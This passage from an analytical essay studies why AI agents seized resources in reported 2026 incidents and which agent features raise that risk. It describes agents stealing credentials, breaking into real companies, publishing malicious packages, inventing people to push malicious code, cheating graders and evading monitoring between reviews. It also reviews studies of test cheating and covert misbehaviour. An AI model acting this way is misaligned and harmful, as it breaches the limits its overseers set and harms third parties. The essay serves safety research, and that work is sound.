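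OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least about 20,000, so the 1,200 that found the board were at most about 6% of them. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. A model that would seldom start such an attack alone may still readily join one, so a single agent starting an attack could be enough to involve many others.

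### Real targets taken for a game

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which an agent broke into the real systems of three organisations. In each run, the agent had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that supplied the tests.

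Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. When the agents had trouble reaching the simulated target, they attacked the real company, took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Of these incidents, the run with Claude Mythos 5 came closest to a textbook attempt to acquire resources. The agent set out to publish a malicious software package on a public registry. It needed an account to do so, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy one. When they all failed, it found a free email provider that didn't block it. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.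 One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Early in this run, the agent wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, where they had to find protected data. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to push for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided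 in several cases.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, across nine of its 43 runs, and the other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. The gap may exaggerate the difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a second-hand account, reports that one Mythos 5 run created 145 GitHub repositories, but AISI's own summary doesn't give that figure.

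| Agents | What people told them to do | What they gained or spread | Did it serve the task? | Features that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Break into a program through one specified flaw | Credentials, private data and control of machines; tools and messages for other agents | They expected it to, but it apparently didn't | Runs of several days, a shared memory, a route to the internet, persistence |
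| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a flag in a simulated network | Login details and access to a company's database | No, it was the wrong company | Internet access, switching targets after a failure |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's test) | The same | A package that ran on 15 systems; a security company's credentials | The agent thought so, but the systems had no part in the test | Internet access, recovery from one setback after another |
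| An unreleased Claude model | The same | Access to one company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | No, and the agent stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Internet access, switching targets after a failure |
| Claude Mythos 5 (UK AISI's test) | Find protected data in a simulated network | Accounts, messages and files that later agents reused | The agent meant it to, but the most serious attempts failed | Internet access, persistence, notes left in public |

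Tool use and failure recovery appear in every row. Long-lived memory mattered mainly where agents could read one another's notes. The effect of a longer planning horizon is harder to see, but the agents on OpenAI's board did consider how much budget they had left. The coordinating agent, which had plenty, took on research projects lasting days and appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs. This roughly fits the arithmetic of detours, since a long investigation is worthwhile only for an agent with a long time left to use the results.

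These incidents don't give a general rate. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, across a large and varied set of tests. AISI gave agents open internet access in a single hard challenge and counted any action outside its scope, which occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about one in twelve.

### What spread, if not copies

In December 2025, UK AISI said it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That still seems to be true, at least for working copies of a model. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of its incidents, and the published accounts of the other two don't describe an agent copying a model's weights anywhere. These accounts don't prove that it has never happened. METR studied less than three weeks at one company, and nearly all the transcripts it read came from the last week.

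Other kinds of proliferation did happen, and some outlasted the agents responsible. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents running on an OpenAI model other than the two involved in the attack came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain administrator access to the software service.

Agents also found a substitute for copying themselves. The agent that opened the message board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, another agent appeared with the same task and a far larger budget, and the first sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent took over the research and expanded it to hundreds of agents. Without any transfer of model weights, the first agent's work could now continue after its own run ended, using computing time that OpenAI had set aside for something else.

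Earlier in 2026, METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust. That judgment is consistent with a campaign that ran for days without staff understanding it and ended once they intervened.

### How far the tests invited it

Researchers have also tested for this kind of behaviour deliberately, as in *Instrumental Choices* and the shutdown tests that Thorstad discusses. A standard objection is that such tests invite the result. If a test puts somebody else's credits within reach of a model facing a deadline, the model may take them because the setup resembles a puzzle or story in which taking them is the expected move.

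This objection is stronger against the shutdown tests than against *Instrumental Choices*, where the official route nearly always worked. It also partly applies to the incidents. A hacking contest rewards whoever finds a way in, although nobody planted Hugging Face's credentials for the agents to find. Anthropic's agents at first had good reason to think everything they could reach was part of the game, because their prompt included this. UK AISI never told its agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need the instruction.

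The objection fails for agents that recognised the limits and crossed them anyway, because the test tempted them but did not mislead them about those limits. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and continued. Agents on OpenAI's board wrote that the attack was out of scope but still joined it.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It ran the test both with the bare instructions it uses for research models and with the scaffold and system prompt from its commercial products. The commercial setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the starting rate.

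This large effect supports the sceptics' view that clear instructions remove much of the apparent defiance. It is less reassuring for a company that runs many agents. Suppose one run in 30 oversteps under the bare instructions and one in 3,000 under the better ones. Among 20,000 agents with the better instructions, about seven would still overstep. A single agent was enough to open the message board.

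OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. An investigator who worked on METR's report, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI's timeline makes "rare" hard to accept. Its agents were leaving each other notes in May and had taken administrator rights in June. UK AISI also saw agents reuse one another's accounts within weeks of the attack. Impossible tasks are not unusual either. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. Outside training, any job becomes temporarily impossible when an account reaches its quota and nobody is available to raise it.

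### A means, a task or a reward

These cases have three main possible explanations. The agents may have sought resources because resources help with almost any goal, they may have been overzealous about finishing the task, or they may have been doing what had been rewarded in training. The explanations overlap, but they predict different behavior in particular situations.

Some evidence supports instrumental convergence. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample of 100 showed a broad interest in credentials or infrastructure, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the group. By 13 July, agents had administrator credentials for OpenAI's software service, and METR couldn't tell whether they had used them. This looks like the weak form of Thorstad's Goal Pursuit thesis. Anthropic said it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own, but that doesn't count against the thesis,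 which is about means and applies equally to assigned goals.

But the search for resources was narrow. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, then settled for a free route. The coordinating agent on OpenAI's board seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the programs they were meant to attack.

The agents didn't reliably protect themselves. Several volunteered for experiments that risked ending their runs, and at least one run did end that way. Omohundro's list of drives wouldn't predict this. It makes more sense on Gallow's account, in which an agent compares what it would gain with what it would lose. An agent that believes the scorer will fail it anyway has little to lose by risking its run.

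A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Planned Obsolescence post suggests a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. The effect of task difficulty supports this. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part.

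Overzealousness explains Anthropic's incidents well, because for most of each run the agents were attacking what they took to be the target. It explains the Hugging Face attack less well. The task was to break in through a particular flaw, and an overzealous agent would have kept looking for a way to do that. These agents had often concluded that it was impossible and were trying to make it look as if they had succeeded. Difficulty doesn't fully explain UK AISI's results. A misconfigured prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

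The case for reward-seeking comes from OpenAI's review of its models' training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to give a post on a practice website a particular date, which the site didn't allow. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the date, and was also rewarded. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack, and in one of those runs, so did attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. The research model had also done some of its training while the earlier message boards existed.

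This evidence predates the attack, so it can help explain why the agents thought of cheating, but it is still a correlation that OpenAI found in its own records. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR's own inquiry didn't cover training.

The agents that risked their own runs to gather information for others don't fit the version of this reading in which each agent was trying to maximise its own score. One agent set up a script to report on the scorer after its own run ended, and noted in its reasoning that this would help its peers but not itself. However, OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate, and thinks the improvised boards grew out of training that rewarded helping other agents. An agent can keep a habit that was rewarded in the past without calculating whether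 it will be rewarded now.

This habit version of reward-seeking seems the most convincing explanation of the Hugging Face attack. It is the only one of the three readings that accounts for the agents' obsession with a scorer, their cheating and their generosity. Instrumental convergence is still relevant, because nobody had trained the agents to seek Hugging Face's credentials in particular, and they took them because credentials gave them access. In Anthropic's incidents, overzealousness and a false belief about the surroundings explain most of what happened, without assuming that the agents were thinking about a score.

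An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give agents a task that they can finish by permitted means, make it clear that nobody will score the result, and leave a working key to an unrelated account within reach. An agent that is merely overzealous should ignore the key, because it doesn't help with the task. An agent that collects resources as a general means might take it anyway, in case it is useful later. If agents took the key only in versions of the test with a scorer, that would suggest they were seeking reward.

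## Which features change the risk most

The agents in the 2026 incidents had long runs, tools and persistence all at once, and some also had a shared memory, so the incidents can't show how much each feature contributed. A simple formula makes it easier to consider the features one at a time. Suppose an agent makes n decisions in a run, and at a share o of them a resource it has no permission to take is within reach. Each time, the agent tries to take the resource with probability a, and an attempt succeeds with probability s. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unauthorised acquisition during the run is

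1 − (1 − o·a·s)^n.

The formula also covers proliferation if o is the share of decisions at which the agent could start or leave something where nobody wants it.

The values in the table are illustrative, not measured. In every row a is 0.01, so the agent makes an attempt at one opportunity in a hundred. The two values of s are the chances of finishing a 100-step job when the agent repairs none of its errors and when it repairs 80% of them.

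| Case | n | o | s | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| Longer run | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Better recovery | 100 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 6.5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Nothing within reach | Any | 0 | Any | 0 |

When the chance is small, it is approximately n × o × a × s, so doubling any of the four quantities roughly doubles it. To rank the features, we therefore also need to know how much each one changes these quantities in practice.

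### Where independence fails

Real decisions aren't independent, partly because some models and tasks are much riskier than others. In *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the shortcut cases. Suppose the average value of a is still 0.01, but all the attempts come from a tenth of runs, in which a is 0.1. The chance of an event in a long run with good recovery then falls from 49% to 10%, because the risky runs almost always produce an event and the others never do. At the starting values, the chance hardly changes. If a few combinations of model and task account for most attempts, the formula overstates how often long runs produce an event, and a company would gain more from finding those combinations than from shortening every run.

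When agents' actions depend on one another, events happen in bursts. On OpenAI's message board, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of other agents. Multiplying the risk of a single run by the number of runs would not have predicted this.

The quantities also affect one another. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of their shortcut cases and confirmed 83 as shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, so *a* can rise when a permitted attempt fails and isn't a fixed trait of an agent. If Gallow is right that agents compare what a resource would give them with the trouble of getting it, *a* can also rise with *o* and *s*.

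### What each feature changes

Tool permissions set o. The usual argument for putting them first is that if no forbidden resource is within reach, nothing else about the agent matters. Reducing a to zero would work just as well, but nobody can confirm that an agent's a is zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* in 168 runs each. Even if those runs were independent, the results would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% for each model. An administrator who moves a key, however, can check that the agent can no longer read it. But o is rarely zero for every resource. An agent that can't read another team's key may still be able to open free accounts.

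Failure recovery raises s about fivefold in the table, but only because the table assumes a scheme of 100 steps. An agent that gets 98% of steps right will succeed at a one-step scheme, such as using a key it has found, 98% of the time without recovery. Recovery also raises n, since an agent that gives up early makes fewer decisions. In a 100-step job, an agent that never repairs an error takes about 43 steps on average before it finishes or fails for good, compared with about 83 for an agent that repairs 80% of its errors. Recovery also raises a, because an agent that looks for another way after a refusal will sometimes find a forbidden one.

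The planning horizon mainly affects *a*, because a longer horizon gives an agent more motive for slow schemes, such as earning money to rent a server. It adds little motive for using exposed keys. Longer runs raise *n* directly, even if the agent never plans beyond its next step.

Memory can raise o by carrying information from one session to the next. Suppose an agent works in ten sessions of 100 decisions each and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a usable key at each decision. If it forgets every key when the session ends, it has a key available at about 5% of its decisions. If it writes keys down, that rises to about 37%. Memory can also raise or lower a, depending on whether it retains the agent's limits.

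### Experiments that vary one thing

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an ablation as removing one component of a system and repeating the evaluation with everything else fixed. If the prompt or the token budget also changes, the difference in results can't be attributed to the component alone. OpenAI's comparison of its bare research setup with its commercial one has this problem, since both the scaffold and the system prompt changed.

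Few safety experiments meet this standard for any of the four features, and no published experiment seems to have varied all four while counting unauthorised acquisitions. The closest is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which studied cheating on software tests. It altered the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. The study then changed one part of the setup at a time.

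| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Allow several submissions, with feedback on failed tests | Rose from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models |
| Hide the tests from the agent | Fell to near zero |
| Let the agent stop and flag the task for a human | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3; much smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Use a stricter prompt | Fell from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 on short coding problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects |

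In *ImpossibleBench*, access to the tests affected cheating much more than retries did. The formula would predict this for a cheat that takes only a few steps, because s is already high and recovery can add little. Retries could matter more in a long scheme, which the benchmark doesn't test. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, possible tasks. Read-only access restored their performance, but they could still cheat in other ways.

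The best evidence on run length is only a correlation. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux machine for a total of 2,800 tasks. They looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. An AI judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The rate was 1.0% in tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20.

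A constant risk per turn would explain only part of the gap. If the short tasks took four turns on average, it would give an 18-turn task a rate of about 4.4%. The extra risk could come from agents trying less acceptable methods when the good ones fail on a hard task. Causation could also run the other way, because unrequested actions use up turns. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so it doesn't arise only because some tasks are both long and tempting. But it was clear in only two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, and some of Gemini's cases were confusion, in which it saw a list of upcoming tasks and started on them without being asked.

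In the same study, Grok 4 Fast tried hard tasks for only four or five turns before moving on. It had no cases of power-seeking, and it completed at most 43% of the tasks in any version of the test, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. This fits the idea that recovering from failure makes agents both riskier and more useful, but Grok 4 Fast differs from the other models in many ways besides giving up early.

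In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a misaligned goal and found that it carried over to a later session's actions much more often with a memory tool (71% of runs) than without one (11%). When the first agent had no such goal, later sessions never acted on one. Ying and colleagues' experiment with lost and restored limits is more relevant to ordinary agents, because nobody had given those agents a bad goal.

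Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the model and scaffold fixed and varied the agent's situation. Shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 when the official route didn't work. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. Agents apparently responded to whether a shortcut was useful, as the convergence thesis predicts, and hardly at all to dramatic wording. The blocked route is part of the agent's situation rather than one of the four features, but it brings failure recovery into play.

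Other studies hold the scaffold fixed and change the model. Air and colleagues ran three generations of Claude Opus in one scaffold, so better scaffolding can't explain the rise in instructed replication. But a newer model may plan further ahead, recover better and know more about installing software, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes. Their Qwen agents ran in different scaffolds, so comparing Qwen with Claude mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold.

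### Goals and training

Some of the evidence suggests that what an agent is trying to do, and how its developer trained it, matter more than horizon, memory, tools or recovery. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied twelve factors independently across 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces, and collected 628,653 samples. They counted actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. Four factors had the largest effects:

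- giving the AI a goal in its prompt;
- a conflict between its values and those of the people around it;
- an explicit instruction to avoid actions that people would disapprove of;
- instructions to act independently or to consult people.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) likewise found that adding an explicit long-term goal raised covert misbehaviour from about a quarter of runs to about three quarters, while pressure to succeed added little. This result needs some discounting because the goals included self-preservation and gaining influence, so the experiment came close to measuring whether agents seek power when asked to. The researchers had also kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved.

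Differences between models support the same conclusion. In *Instrumental Choices*, all models used the same scaffold, but Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17% of runs and two other models never did. Training is a likely reason, though the comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of ability.

In the formula, goals and training determine much of a, and these studies are good evidence that a varies enormously, but not that the other quantities vary less. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test memory, tool access, retries or run length. The closest factor they tested was the amount of irrelevant text in the agent's context, which made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less. A goal written into a prompt is also a poor substitute for one produced by training. Because the quantities multiply, good training and a locked account can both help explain a low risk, and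 a company that halves both o and a cuts a small risk to a quarter.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the usefulness of an unsanctioned action had little effect on whether agents took it, which counts against a simple strategic explanation of misbehaviour. This seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where usefulness did have an effect. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their prompts signalled this factor more subtly than the others, so the agents may have missed it. In *Instrumental Choices*, the agents worked with files and tools and could find out for themselves what the shortcut did.

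### Effects in the other direction

A longer run gives people more time to check on the agent. If a monitor stops four out of five attempts that would otherwise succeed, s falls from 0.67 back to about 0.13, which cancels the gain from recovery in the table. To cancel a tenfold increase in run length, it would have to stop nine out of ten. Checking works better against slow schemes. If each hourly review has a 30% chance of detecting a problem, the reviews will catch a five-hour scheme about 83% of the time, but an agent can find and use a key between two reviews.

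People may also check an agent less as they get used to it. According to *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online review of research on agents, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they may have moved from approving each action to intervening when something looked wrong.

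Better memory can keep an agent within its limits. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes a scaffold that stores the rules an agent has learned about its workplace and tracks the current state of the records it handles. Removing the stored rules did more damage than removing any other component, because the agent no longer knew about side effects that its tools didn't report. Without state tracking, the agent could lose track of its progress in a long job and take actions that were no longer appropriate. A separate layer that approved code before it ran made the agent safer without lowering the share of tasks it completed.

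Retries also help with permitted work. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the share of ordinary tasks that agents solved from 80% to 83%, and the five-point rise in cheating applied only to tasks with broken tests. If one task in twenty had broken tests, retries would produce about eleven extra honest solutions for each extra cheat. That might be a good trade for coding tasks, where a cheat usually means bad software, but it would be a worse one if the cheat were a break-in at another company.

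Capable agents may also ask for help more often. *Long-Horizon Autonomy* reports that on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This doesn't show that more capable models ask more often than weaker ones, and the ratio would also be high if people almost never interrupted. *Instrumental Choices* provides a more telling, direct comparison of two agents that each faced a budget shortfall of 500 credits and an official route that didn't work. GLM-5.1 moved credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

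Agents ask more often when they have an approved way to do so. The flag in *ImpossibleBench* cut GPT-5's cheating by five sixths, and in a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, an approved way to report an obstacle cut shortcuts by the Gemini models from 13 in 18 runs to 4. But asking can leave an urgent task undone. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, a user told the agent to send an urgent email, and recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned behaviour because the email didn't go out, and a user with a deadline might have agreed, but they also thought the models' reasons might have been harmless.

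### A tentative order and a way to test it

Tool permissions probably change the risk most, because they are the only feature that people can remove entirely for a given resource and then check. The order of the other features depends on how long the scheme takes. For a quick acquisition, such as using a key from a configuration file, memory comes second, since it determines whether the agent still has the key and remembers any rule about using it. Failure recovery adds little to such a short act, though it may prompt the attempt, and planning horizon comes last. Training and instructions probably matter more for quick acquisitions than anything except permissions. For a slow scheme, such as earning money and setting up a copy on a rented server, failure recovery comes second and planning horizon third. Memory is a close fourth, and it would move up if the scheme had to continue across several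 sessions. The evidence for ranking permissions first is fairly good, but one good experiment could easily change the rest of the order.

That experiment would use a single model, prompt and token budget, and give every combination of settings the same jobs. Zhuang and colleagues tested their recovery system in roughly this way, removing one part at a time while GPT-5.4, the scaffold and 82 tasks stayed the same. To rank the four features, researchers could vary:

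- permissions, by placing another team's key where the agent can or can't read it;
- recovery, by allowing one attempt at each failed step or ten, within the same total number of steps;
- memory, by clearing the notes between sessions, keeping all of them, or keeping only the rules;
- horizon, by describing the job as short or long, so that a second machine pays off only in the long version.

Nobody can switch off an agent's planning horizon, so the last comparison tests only whether the agent responds to how much work lies ahead. The key should look real but give no access, so that researchers can count attempts without causing harm. They could test separately how often attempts succeed. They would need to run all 24 combinations, because removing features one at a time from a single starting setup could miss cases where two features reinforce each other.

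This comparison takes many runs because the events are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, researchers need about 1,140 runs per memory setting, or about 3,400 for three settings. At thirty hours a run, that is more than 100,000 hours of agent time. They could avoid most of it by starting every run from a copy of the same job at hour thirteen, shortly before the provider refuses another machine. But every agent would then begin with the same history, so the experiment would miss any effect the memory settings have in the first thirteen hours.
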